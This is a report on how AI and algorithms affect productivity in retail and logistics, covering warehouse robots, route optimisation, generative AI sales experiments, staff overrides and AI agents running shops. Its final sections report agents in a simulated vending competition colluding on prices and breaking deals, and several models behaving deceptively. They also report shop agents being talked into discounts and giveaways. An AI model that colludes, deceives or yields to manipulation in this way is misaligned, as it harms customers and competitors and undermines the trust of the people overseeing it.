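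INFORMS, an association of operations researchers, also reports a 3.16% rise in "productivity". The underlying study, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work*, describes this figure as a rise in the volume of work on the platform, which could partly reflect longer hours. The figure may also overstate the gain for Instacart as a whole, because shoppers who finish sooner can take orders that other shoppers would have filled.

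The speed gain is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. An earlier paper on Instacart's AI guidance, *The Impact of AI Technology on the Productivity of Gig Economy Workers* (Knight, Mitrofanov and Netessine, 2023), found that consulting the more complex routing guidance took time and lengthened picking. It also found that the guidance helped less experienced shoppers catch up, whereas the later study found larger gains for experienced ones. Knight works for Maplebear, the company that operates Instacart.

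### Robots on the warehouse floor

*Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) describes two main types of warehouse robots that work alongside people. "Goods-to-person" robots carry whole shelves to a worker who stays at one station. "Autonomous mobile robots" resemble motorised carts, and many accompany a picker through the aisles. Both reduce walking, so large gains in picks per hour are plausible.

The published figures on output come mostly from companies that use the robots. DHL, the logistics company, puts the increase in units picked per hour at 30% to 180%. That range is too wide to be much use to a company deciding whether to buy robots. Amazon estimates that its newest warehouses, which combine several kinds of robot, will be 25% more productive.

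Such estimates can leave out some staff. Amazon says the robots at its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, require 30% more employees in maintenance, reliability and engineering. Suppose an older warehouse has 900 people handling goods and 100 technicians. If the 25% gain counts only the people handling goods, the new warehouse needs 720 of them and 130 technicians for the same output. Output per worker across all staff then rises by about 18%.

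*Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (MH&L News, 2024) reports an experiment in which picking was 8.3% more productive when the worker led the robot than when the robot led the worker.

Amazon's latest software for coordinating robots is DeepFleet, which the company announced in 2025 along with its millionth robot. On a busy floor, robots block each other, and the delays spread. *DeepFleet* (2025), a technical paper by Amazon Robotics, describes four models that learn to predict the robots' movements from the company's records. The most accurate model predicts each robot's next action from its recent moves and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. Repeating this step gives a forecast for the whole floor.

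Amazon Robotics tested the models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that it had kept out of training, forecasting 60 seconds ahead. One of its measures is

congestion delay = (actual travel time − travel time if robots never got in each other's way) ÷ actual travel time.

The best model's forecast of the share of travel time that robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4%. If the true share were 20%, a typical forecast would be about 19.3% or 20.7%. A model that treated the warehouse floor as an image was off by 187%.

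These results show that the model can predict congestion, but not that it can reduce it. *DeepFleet* presents congestion forecasting and better routing as possible uses of the models. Amazon's announcement promises a 10% improvement in robots' travel time but gives no baseline or test design. If robots spend half their working time travelling, a 10% cut in travel time would let the same fleet deliver about 5% more shelves. But if pickers always have a shelf waiting, they will pick no faster, and Amazon will gain only by running fewer robots.

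### Better methods and faster work

Robots can raise picks per hour by cutting wasted time or by making people work harder, and the two are difficult to separate. Suppose a picker needs 36 seconds per item, 24 to walk and 12 to find and lift the product, which allows 100 picks an hour. If a robot brings the shelves, the picker no longer has to walk and can do 300 an hour without finding or lifting products any faster. If managers then set a target of 360, the picker has 10 seconds for each item. Only the last 60 picks come from faster movements, but even at 300 the picker is lifting three times as many items an hour, without the breaks that walking gave their arms.

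Injury records fit this account. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) studied Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020 and found that those with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries are those that make people miss work, while non-severe ones, such as sprains, often lead to lighter duties (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, 2025). The researchers attribute at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries to the faster pace. They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Some who worked with robots described the job as less exhausting, but some also said they were expected to pick items at two to three times the rate expected elsewhere.

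Robots increase the total number of injuries if a warehouse without them has more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones. A simpler comparison by journalists at the Center for Investigative Reporting found injury rates 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Amazon disputed how the journalists classified serious injuries. In both studies, robotic warehouses may also differ from the others in ways that affect injuries, such as the goods they handle.

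Amazon's internal research gives more direct evidence about pace. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”*, a December 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate committee, describes a company study of a period in the pandemic when Amazon stopped disciplining workers who missed speed targets. The study found that this lowered injury risk. Managers refused to make the change permanent because it might reduce productivity, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*.

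The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* reports that another internal study estimated a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury rose. If each pick takes one such movement, the picker in the example, at 300 picks an hour, reaches that limit in under six and a half hours. Amazon rejects the committee's argument and says injuries would have risen as the company became faster if the argument were right. But other safety measures could have reduced injuries over the same years.

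Speed pressure also depends on the company. Cornell University's *Fast deliveries worsen conditions for e-commerce warehouse workers* (2026) summarises surveys in which employees at Amazon's online-order warehouses reported more intense and dangerous work than employees at Walmart's. Kowalski surveyed more than 1,500 workers at 16 warehouses of one American retailer that used robots, conveyors or hand-pulled carts. Workers in the robotic warehouses were less satisfied and more inclined to quit than workers in warehouses with carts, and about as dissatisfied as workers in warehouses with conveyors. If they do quit more often, the time spent hiring and training replacements offsets part of the gain in items picked per hour.

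### Loading and routing at UPS

The American parcel company UPS found that a short route is of little use if the driver can't find the parcels. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017), by Holland, Levis and colleagues at UPS, describes how the company computerised its deliveries. Loaders used to fill up to three vans from memory, arranging parcels along a fixed "base route". From 2003, new software printed a label for each parcel showing its van and shelf position. UPS estimates that by 2011, before most drivers had optimised routes, this and related planning software were saving 85 million miles of driving a year.

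UPS then built ORION, which sets the order of a driver's 140 to 160 stops. It uses search methods from operations research rather than machine learning. The number of possible orders for 150 stops has 263 digits, so ORION can't check them all and searches for a good one.

The first version looked for the cheapest route that met the promised delivery times, and it failed in field tests. Its routes changed from day to day and ignored how the vans were loaded, so drivers spent longer looking for parcels. The maps were also inaccurate. The second version therefore minimised a broader cost:

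route cost = driving and serving customers + waiting + lateness + departure from the usual order.

For example, if a customer has usually been between the third and tenth stop, ORION adds a penalty for any other position. The penalty makes routes somewhat longer to save time inside the van.

UPS first tested the system at a whole depot with about 20 drivers, in York, Pennsylvania. Testing the whole depot avoided counting some drivers' shorter routes while ignoring others' longer ones. The depot's overall result improved only after the team had corrected the data and maps and trained the staff.

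By December 2015, UPS had spent most of the $295 million that ORION would cost, and estimated that it had already saved $320 million. It expected to save $300 million to $400 million and 100 million miles a year once all 55,000 of its American drivers were using ORION. The mileage saving is about 7 miles per driver per working day, or 40 metres per parcel. UPS also estimates that one unproductive minute per driver per day costs it $15 million a year. At that rate, the expected annual saving in dollars equals 20 to 27 minutes of each driver's day, or somewhat less after subtracting fuel.

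All these figures come from UPS. A unit that reports to the finance chief and had no stake in the project checked them, but this was still an internal check. The way UPS introduced ORION may also have inflated the results. Before each launch, staff corrected maps, updated time standards and reviewed the base routes, which could have saved time even without ORION. The launch team then stayed at each depot until performance had improved by a set amount for at least two weeks. Any estimate based on those weeks would be too high, because a depot could meet the target during an unusually good fortnight.

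### Drivers looking for customers

A UPS driver starts the day with a list of addresses, but couriers for meal and grocery platforms often have to wait for the next order. Software that predicts demand could save them time. Some of the best evidence on this comes from taxis. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) studied an app in Yokohama, Japan, that suggests where to drive to find a passenger, using data on 520 drivers and 62,309 searches in December 2019.

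Drivers chose when to switch the app on, and used it for 5% of searches. Searches with the app took 15.6 minutes on average, compared with 11.7 minutes without it, but only because drivers turned to the app when passengers were scarce. Kanazawa and colleagues compared each driver's searches with and without the app, adjusting for district, date and hour, and found that the app shortened searches by 5.1%. As a check, they used the previous passenger's destination as part of an instrumental variable, since a driver who ends up in an unfamiliar district is more likely to switch the app on. This gave a similar reduction of 4.7%.

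The least skilled third of drivers, judged by how quickly they had found passengers in earlier months, saved 7.4%, the middle third saved 6.1%, and the most skilled third saved almost nothing. The Instacart study also found that guidance helped less skilled workers catch up, though they needed experience to benefit fully. The taxi data can't confirm that experience matters in this way, because they don't include how long each driver had been in the job.

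Searching took up 58% of drivers' working time, so a 5.1% cut in search time would allow about 3% more rides per hour. Fares per ride didn't change noticeably. But Kanazawa and colleagues warn that drivers with the app may be taking passengers from other drivers. If every driver used the app and the number of passengers stayed the same, passengers might wait less, but drivers as a group would complete no more rides.

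## Generative AI in online shops: seven experiments at one platform

In seven experiments at one large shopping platform, generative AI raised sales in several uses, mostly where customers had previously had little help. The experiments are much weaker evidence that it raised productivity, because an online shop that adds a chatbot and sells more may be taking customers from its rivals.

### What the platform tested

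The platform, which sells goods across borders, ran the experiments between September 2023 and June 2024. Fang, Yuan and colleagues analysed them, and Columbia Business School, where two of the team work, published a summary. The platform randomly chose which products got the AI version in the test of advertising titles, and which customers got it in the other six experiments.

| Use of AI | What the comparison group got | Sample and length | Effect | 95% interval |
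|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | An automatic message that no service was available | 44,614 customers, two months | Sales +16.3% | +5% to +28% |
| Rewriting search queries | Plain translation | 1.8 million customers, nine days in each of three languages | Sales +2.9% | +0.1% to +5.7% |
| Product descriptions | The existing text, if any | 4.8 million customers, one week in each of five languages | Sales +2.1% | +0.4% to +3.7% |
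| Push messages on phones | About 2,000 messages, mostly written by staff | 13.7 million customers, one day | Sales +1.6% | −5% to +8% |
| Titles of Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products, 12 days | Sales −4.5% | −12% to +3% |
| Contesting chargebacks | Outsourced staff, mostly using templates | About 30,000 customers, two months | Success rate +15% | Not reported |
| Translating live chats | Filipino staff writing in English | About 200,000 customers, one month | Satisfaction +5.2% | Not reported |

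The intervals for sales are calculated from the researchers' standard errors. For live chats and chargebacks (customer requests to reverse a card payment), the platform supplied only its own analysts' estimates.

In the push-message experiment, clicks rose by a statistically significant 3.1%, but the test can't establish whether sales rose. Only about 40% of the treated customers received AI-written messages, which dilutes the effect, and few people buy anything on a given day because of a message.

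The AI-written advertising titles probably did some harm. Google showed those adverts 7.7% less often, and clicks fell by 10.3%. The platform had not trained its model on shopping adverts, and the model dropped popular phrases. For one pair of sunglasses, it removed "New Arrival" from the start of the title, the part shoppers notice most. Google may also have ranked AI-written titles lower.

### A chatbot compared with no answer

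The chatbot's gain is by far the largest, but its comparison group got no help. The platform reserved its human staff for problems after a purchase, so customers who asked about the platform's own products before buying normally received an automatic message, which may have put some of them off.

Further tests compared the chatbot with human staff, and with a combination in which staff took over the questions that the chatbot couldn't resolve.

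| Who answered | Sales per customer | Compared with no service | Compared with human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.69 | – | −11% |
| Human staff | $1.89 | +12% | – |
| Chatbot | $1.96 | +16.3% | +3.7% |
| Chatbot, then staff if needed | $2.11 | +25.0% | +11.5% |

Human staff would have achieved about three-quarters of the chatbot's gain. The difference between the two is not statistically significant and could be anywhere from 6% in favour of the staff to 14% in favour of the chatbot. The chatbot and staff together appear to do better than staff alone, but that result is only marginally significant.

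A shop that leaves customers' questions unanswered might therefore see a gain like the platform's. If staff already answer them, replacing those staff with a similar chatbot would probably change sales little, and the main benefit would be a smaller payroll.

The product descriptions show the same pattern. Nearly half of the platform's own products had little or no descriptive text. In the English-language test, AI descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products whose existing text had fewer than 50 words, but had almost no effect on sales of products with longer text.

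### More buyers or bigger baskets

Sales per customer can rise because more customers buy or because each buyer spends more:

1 + change in sales ≈ (1 + change in share who buy) × (1 + change in average basket).

| | Share of customers who bought | Average basket | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | +21.7% | −4.5% | +16.3% |
| Search | +1.2% | +1.5% | +2.9% |
| Descriptions | +1.3% | +0.8% | +2.1% |
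| Push messages | +3.0% | −1.3% | +1.6% |

All four increases in the share of buyers are statistically significant, and none of the changes in basket size is. Fang and colleagues conclude that the AI mainly turned more visitors into buyers, probably by making products easier to find and understand. The chatbot's gain clearly came mainly from extra buyers, but bigger baskets account for more than half of the estimated gain from search, where the true change in basket size could be anything from −1% to +4%.

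The extra buyers don't seem to have regretted their purchases. Return rates did not rise significantly in any of the four tests, and they fell by 3.9% with the new descriptions and by 11.4% with the push messages. Customers' ratings did not get significantly worse either.

Customers who had bought little in the previous month responded most. The chatbot raised sales by 28% among customers below the median for purchases that month, and by 7% among the rest. The figures were 7% and −1% for search, 6% and zero for descriptions, and 21% and −6% for push messages. People who know a shop less well probably have more trouble finding and judging its products. Most of the differences between sellers are too uncertain to support the larger gains for smaller and newer sellers described in Columbia Business School's summary.

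### The estimate of $5 per customer a year

To estimate a yearly gain, the researchers multiplied the extra sales in each test by the number of such test periods in a year.

| Use | Extra sales per customer in the test | Multiplied by | Extra sales per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | $0.274 | 6 | $1.64 |
| Search | $0.065 | 40.6 | $2.63 |
| Descriptions | $0.010 | 52.1 | $0.54 |
| Push messages | $0.001 | 365 | $0.37 |
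| Total | | | $5.18 |

The push-message figure is scaled up to estimate the effect if every treated customer had received an AI-written message. A more cautious estimate omits this scaling and counts only what the chatbot adds to human staff, which lowers the total to $4.63.

Both totals include only the four uses with positive estimates, and one of those estimates isn't statistically significant. Search contributes half of the higher total, and its 95% interval runs from $0.13 to $5.13 a year. The calculation assumes that a typical customer asks the chatbot a question every two months. If only one in ten customers does, the chatbot adds $0.16 instead of $1.64, and the higher total falls to $3.70.

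The $5 is also sales, not profit. If the platform kept a gross margin of 30%, like the example shop in the first section, $5.18 of sales would bring in $1.55 before the cost of the AI. On goods from independent sellers, it presumably keeps only a commission. The researchers point out that the estimate equals about 6% of the worldwide growth in online sales per user between 2023 and 2024. It is a far smaller share of the sales themselves.

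### From sales to productivity

The February 2026 version of the study had "firm productivity" in its title and treated the extra sales as a gain in total factor productivity. In the notation of the first section,

growth in TFP = growth in output − α × growth in capital − (1 − α) × growth in labour.

If capital and labour stay the same, output and total factor productivity grow at the same rate. The June version, which has "sales productivity" in its title, narrows the claim to short-run sales gains and states that these leave out possible changes in labour and capital. Columbia Business School's summary still describes "true total factor productivity gains".

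The narrower claim is better supported. Prices were the same for both groups, so the increase in sales did not come from higher prices, as it can with pricing software. But "labour stays the same" applies only to the staff who write descriptions and answer questions. Other workers still have to pick, pack and deliver the additional orders. Suppose half of a retailer's labour handles parcels and this work grows in line with sales. If search raises sales by 2.9%, total labour grows by 1.45%. With α at 0.20 and no extra capital, TFP then rises by about 1.7%.

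Fang and colleagues call the AI's computing costs minimal but have no data on the full cost of building and running it. By mid-2025, the platform's software was calling its generative AI tools more than a billion times a day, up from about 50 million daily calls a year earlier. The researchers take this growth as a sign that the tools pay for themselves. It may be one, but companies also expand projects in the hope that they will become profitable.

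Some of the extra sales may have replaced other purchases. The researchers found no significant change in what customers bought elsewhere on the platform, but they can't publish those figures because they are commercially sensitive. They had no data on purchases from other retailers. If half of the extra sales came from rivals, retail as a whole would gain only half as much as the platform. If every rival added the same tools, much of the platform's advantage could disappear.

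The tests were also too short to show whether customers bought more or just bought sooner. A push message might persuade someone to buy shoes on Monday instead of Friday. A one-day test counts that purchase as a new sale, and the yearly estimate multiplies it by 365.

The researchers depended on the platform for all their data. Its managers chose the uses of AI they considered most promising, so the average result of the seven experiments is a poor guide to what AI would do elsewhere in the business. The study does include the advertising titles that failed, which makes it more credible than a list of successes.

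*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Alibaba that measured effects on labour instead. The company randomly gave some of its after-sales chat staff an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and drafted replies, which staff could use, edit or ignore. Those who used the assistant finished chats faster and received higher ratings, while the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly. This is closer to a gain in labour productivity, because staff did the same work in less time. As with faster picking, the company still has to put the saved time to use.

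The gain was also uneven across staff. Workers whose ratings were in the top fifth before the trial got worse ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back. Ni and colleagues found that these workers, who handle several chats at once, spent longer away from each conversation when they used the assistant. A company that gave it only to weaker staff might get most of the benefit and avoid this loss.

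### An assistant for livestream shoppers

In livestream selling, a presenter demonstrates products on video while thousands of viewers type questions, most of which go unanswered. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, tested an assistant that answers viewers privately. It draws on product pages, return policies and current discounts, and its icon waves when it detects a question it can answer. The University of Miami (2025) identifies the platform as Alibaba, which also employs one of the researchers.

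The experiment lasted five days in February 2021, before today's chatbots, and covered 132,199 customers. Customers with the assistant did not click on more products or put more in their baskets, but they placed 3.0% more orders and spent 10.9% more. They also returned a 12.5% smaller share of their purchases.

Like the platform's chatbot, the assistant helped people whose questions would mostly have gone unanswered. But spending rose much more than orders did, so the average value of an order must have grown by almost 8%. The assistant may have made viewers more confident about buying expensive products. The increase could also be due to chance, because a few large purchases can shift the average. Given the spread in the data, the true rise in spending could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

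The effect on returns is also uncertain. An earlier conference paper, apparently on the same experiment, reported a 63% fall. If the later figure is right, the assistant saved the platform and its sellers some of the work of handling returns, which would be a productivity gain beyond the effect on sales.

An assistant can also distract viewers from the presenter. In a follow-up experiment with 150 people, those who watched a video with the assistant rated the information higher, at 5.8 versus 4.4 on a seven-point scale. They also felt more interrupted, at 4.0 versus 2.9. Overall, they were less uncertain about buying, though the purchase was hypothetical.

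### Do newer models sell more?

The largest test with newer models comes from a company that sells such a model. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a randomised trial of Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. From May to September 2026, 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites, mostly shops and travel businesses, saw no agent, Javo, or an agent with the same interface running on OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2. Some visitors to 20 of the sites could chat with human staff instead.

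Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%). The share of visitors who bought, booked or became a sales lead rose by 8.0%, so most of the gain again came from more buyers. Return rates did not rise. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.3% went on to buy or book, compared with 11.2% of those who chatted with human staff. As in the earlier results, the chatbot did clearly better than no service and about as well as a person.

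However, Tannenbaum is chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and nobody registered the trial in advance or independently reviewed the statistics. The paper also appeared before the end of the period in which refunds were to be subtracted from revenue.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent, which implies that it was about 6% lower with the GPT-5.2 agent than with no agent. Visitors who never opened the chat saw the same site with either model, so the whole 16.9% difference must come from the 8% who did. Those visitors were 21.6% more likely to buy with Javo. If they spent the same amount per order with either agent, they would have to bring in about 78% of all revenue. The trial's planning assumptions suggest a share of orders nearer 30%.

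The trial's cost figures are still a useful rough guide. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo, $0.14 with GPT-5.2 and $3.40 with human staff. At the cross-border platform, the chatbot added $0.27 of sales per customer, or about $0.08 of gross profit at a 30% margin. That would cover a conversation with Javo but not one with GPT-5.2. Human staff would have added only $0.20 of sales per customer, which helps explain why the platform didn't offer them before a purchase. The platform's average basket was about $27, and a shop selling expensive goods such as sofas could afford far more per conversation.

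Retailers can't measure an assistant's effect on purchases by comparing customers who use it with customers who don't. Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, studied 31 million users of Ctrip, a Chinese travel platform, and found that its assistant was most popular with older people, women and customers who already used the platform heavily. Heavy users would probably have bought more anyway. A retailer therefore has to randomise who gets access, and even then, the paper notes, access to the assistant may change how people use the ordinary search box. Frequent buyers gained least in the cross-border experiments, so the customers most likely to use an assistant may be the ones whose purchases it changes least.

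## When staff override the system, and when an AI agent runs the shop

Alibaba's chat staff could edit or ignore the replies that their AI assistant drafted, and staff can override many other retail systems too. A manager can change a recommended price, a buyer can change an order, and a packer can choose a different box. A company that tests only the quality of the recommendations can therefore misjudge the system's effect on the business. By contrast, a few small shops have let an AI agent make nearly all the decisions since 2025.

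### From recommendation to result

The gain a company gets, compared with its old way of deciding, is

realised gain = gain if followed × share followed + effect of the changes people make.

Suppose an ordering system would raise the example shop's gross margin by 4% if staff accepted every order, but they accept only 60%.

| What staff do with the other 40% of orders | Effect of their changes | Realised gain |
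|---|---|---|
| Order what they would have ordered before | 0 | 2.4% |
| Order worse than before, which lowers margin on those products by 2% | −0.8% | 1.6% |
| Improve on the system, which raises margin on those products by 6% | +2.4% | 4.8% |

The calculation assumes that the system is equally good on the orders staff accept and the orders they change. This is unlikely, because staff choose which orders to change. For the same reason, a company can't judge overrides by comparing the products staff adjusted with the rest. If staff step in mainly when a product is already doing badly, the adjusted products will do worse than the rest even if the changes help.

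### Price advice at Zara

Zara's clearance pricing software raised revenue by about 5.8% in its pilot. Managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated, so the company expected them to follow the software's advice voluntarily. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that in the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in franchise countries. If the prices managers set themselves were no better or worse than before, the revenue gain would shrink to 3.5% and 2.7% respectively.

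Even these figures may be too high. When a manager's price matches the recommendation, researchers can't tell from the records whether the software changed the manager's mind. Managers who follow the advice only when they already agree with it gain nothing from the software, even if they follow it often.

Most overrides were deeper discounts. Managers were still applying an old rule of cutting the price if the stock was selling too slowly to run out by the end of the sale. Each extra week the stock was likely to last made managers in Zara's own countries 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the advice. The old rule can reduce revenue. If a shop can sell 80 dresses at €20 or all 100 at €15, it earns €1,600 by leaving 20 unsold and €1,500 by selling them all.

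Zara then changed what managers saw on the screen. In 2011 it added the revenue measure that the software was maximising, which had no significant effect. In 2012 it added the previous year's figure, and the share of advice followed in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own countries. This comparison is imperfect because managers in Zara's own countries saw the same change and had helped to design it. The share also rose most among franchise managers who had followed the least advice and fell among those who had followed the most. Some of that is probably chance, because unusually low or high shares tend to move back towards the average.

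### Blocking overrides at Zalando

A company can measure the effect of overrides by blocking some of them at random. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments at Zalando, where an algorithm sets most prices and category managers can deepen the discounts. The managers follow fashion trends that the algorithm can't detect, but they set the same discount in every country.

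The first test lasted 15 days and covered only the half of overrides that ranked worst in Zalando's forecasts. The second lasted 13 days and blocked all overrides for a randomly chosen part of the whole range. The table shows the effects on articles whose prices managers had tried to change.

| Overrides blocked | Prices | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-rated half (12 countries) | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
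| All (8 countries) | +14% | −39% | −38% | No significant change |

The 237% figure is so large partly because these articles were probably earning very little. In the second test, blocking the better-rated half of overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse-rated half seemed to raise it, though the increase was not statistically significant. Zalando would therefore probably earn the most by blocking only the overrides with poor forecast ratings.

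In the first test, blocking the discounts made Zalando more money even though customers bought far fewer clothes. As with the company's other short pricing tests, the results don't include what Zalando later earned from the unsold clothes.

### When staff know more than the system

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found a similar split at a car parts retailer. Merchants' overrides of the company's stocking software reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. The software has years of sales to learn from for an older part but only a short history for a new one, so a merchant who knows which cars local garages repair may have better information about the new part.

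*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports similar results at another large retailer. Managers improved forecasts by overriding the model when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made forecasts worse when they were under pressure from other people in the business or had the wrong incentives.

Staff may also know about a street festival next Saturday, or see that the stock records are wrong. Suppose the software is set to keep 10 units of a product in stock and the record shows 12, but thieves have emptied the shelf. The software orders nothing, the shop sells none, and the record stays at 12. An employee who orders 10 units is right to override the system, although correcting the record would be better because that would also fix later orders.

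Amazon's warehouse managers make a similar case for bypassing software that recommends staffing levels. Shopifreaks' newsletter item *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* reports complaints that the software recommended staffing cuts after a brief slowdown in parcels. Amazon plans to enforce the recommendations more strictly, which will help if the managers are usually wrong, but the complaints alone don't show whether they are.

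Local knowledge adds less to routine orders. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers often postponed orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. In the earlier example of a product that sells 10 units a day, postponing an order by three days uses 30 units, more than the shop's safety stock of 23.

### Packers who want a bigger box

Staff sometimes override advice because it is hard to carry out. Alibaba's software tells warehouse packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. Sometimes the packers had found a better solution. In other cases they couldn't fit everything into the recommended box, or didn't think trying was worth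 the trouble.

Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new software or the old. Among the packages the new software targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

If the whole time saving came from that 5.7-point fall, each avoided switch would have saved about 80% of the time it takes to pack an average package. But the new instructions probably also helped packers who would otherwise have kept struggling with the smaller box. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. If the software now recommends larger boxes, the cost of the extra cardboard and van space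 would reduce that saving.

### Giving the algorithm the final say

Alibaba has also let reinforcement learning systems place orders that staff could not override. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared these systems with the company's human buyers. The systems had fewer stockouts and held less stock. The main comparison ran from August 2020 to November 2021, when Chinese cities were going in and out of lockdown.

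During lockdowns, products managed by people had larger orders but also sold out more often. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, explains in Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* that doubling an order might, for example, lengthen the delivery time by 30% and reduce the share that arrives by 20%. If a supplier normally delivers 100 units in 10 days, an order for 200 would then bring 160 units after 13 days, and the shop may have nothing to sell for the last three days. The more advanced of Alibaba's two systems learned how suppliers respond to large orders and allowed for it.

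The comparison could mislead if people and algorithms handled different products. Alibaba found its algorithms best suited to slow sellers and left many fast sellers to people. In a lockdown, a buyer responsible for toilet paper will see more stockouts than software that orders slower-selling goods, even if both order equally well. The algorithms' advantage may also be smaller in normal times, because Xie and colleagues describe this system as mainly a response to pandemic supply shortages. Alibaba has since replaced it with DeepStock.

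The researchers estimate that for goods with daily sales of $10 million, the simpler system could add $19 million a year to profit (0.5% of sales) and the more advanced one $31 million (0.8%).

The algorithms also cut the number of products each buyer managed by 70%. They probably cut buyers' hours by less, because the products that moved to the algorithms rarely sold and buyers gave more attention to the bestsellers. Buyers still coordinate promotions with the marketing staff and negotiate with suppliers, who sometimes share information that the software doesn't have.

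### An AI shopkeeper in an office

Alibaba's algorithms only place orders, but in 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs gave a large language model a whole shop to run. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the products, set prices, contacted suppliers and answered customers. Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge and played the part of the wholesaler.

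The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It charged $3 for a cola that staff could get free from the fridge next to the shop. Customers talked it into discounts, and it began offering them again within days of announcing that it would stop.

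For the second phase, Anthropic used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and gave the agent better tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

The checking procedure seems to have helped more than a second agent that Anthropic added as chief executive. After this agent was added, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. It approved eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it tended to make the same mistakes.

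People still had to deliver goods, stack shelves and correct the agents' bad decisions. The agents were about to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that American law bans such contracts. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Wall Street Journal journalists who tested a similar machine persuaded the agent to give away its snacks and a PlayStation 5.

### A simulated year and two real shops

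Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the second version, as Epoch AI describes it, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent manages stock well, because agreeing with competitors on high prices can raise its balance just as easily. In a test reported in August 2026, three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating prices, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*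 (2026) reports that several earlier Claude models behaved deceptively and that Claude Fable 5 partly returned to this behaviour.

In 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent running on Google's Gemini a budget of $21,000 to open a real café in Stockholm, with human baristas. The agent arranged electricity, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 in its first weeks. The agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It ordered too much bread on some days, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu.

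Andon Labs attributes this mistake to old orders falling outside the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. In the earlier example where the right order was 43 units, an agent with no record of the 40 already on the way would order 83. Ordinary stock software keeps that record at almost no cost, so an agent that uses it could probably avoid the mistake even without a better model.

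In San Francisco, another agent runs Andon Market, which sells games, candles and books. The shop has a three-year lease and a budget of $100,000. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that the agent chooses the products and sets the prices. In August the agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone first had to remind the agent of a policy it had written itself. By September the shop was losing money quickly, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a local journalist's visit.

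### Why a balance sheet isn't a productivity test

These trials show that agents can do most of a shop manager's individual tasks, and that newer models with better tools make fewer costly mistakes. Agents are less reliable at keeping track of their decisions over several weeks and at resisting customers who try to trick them.

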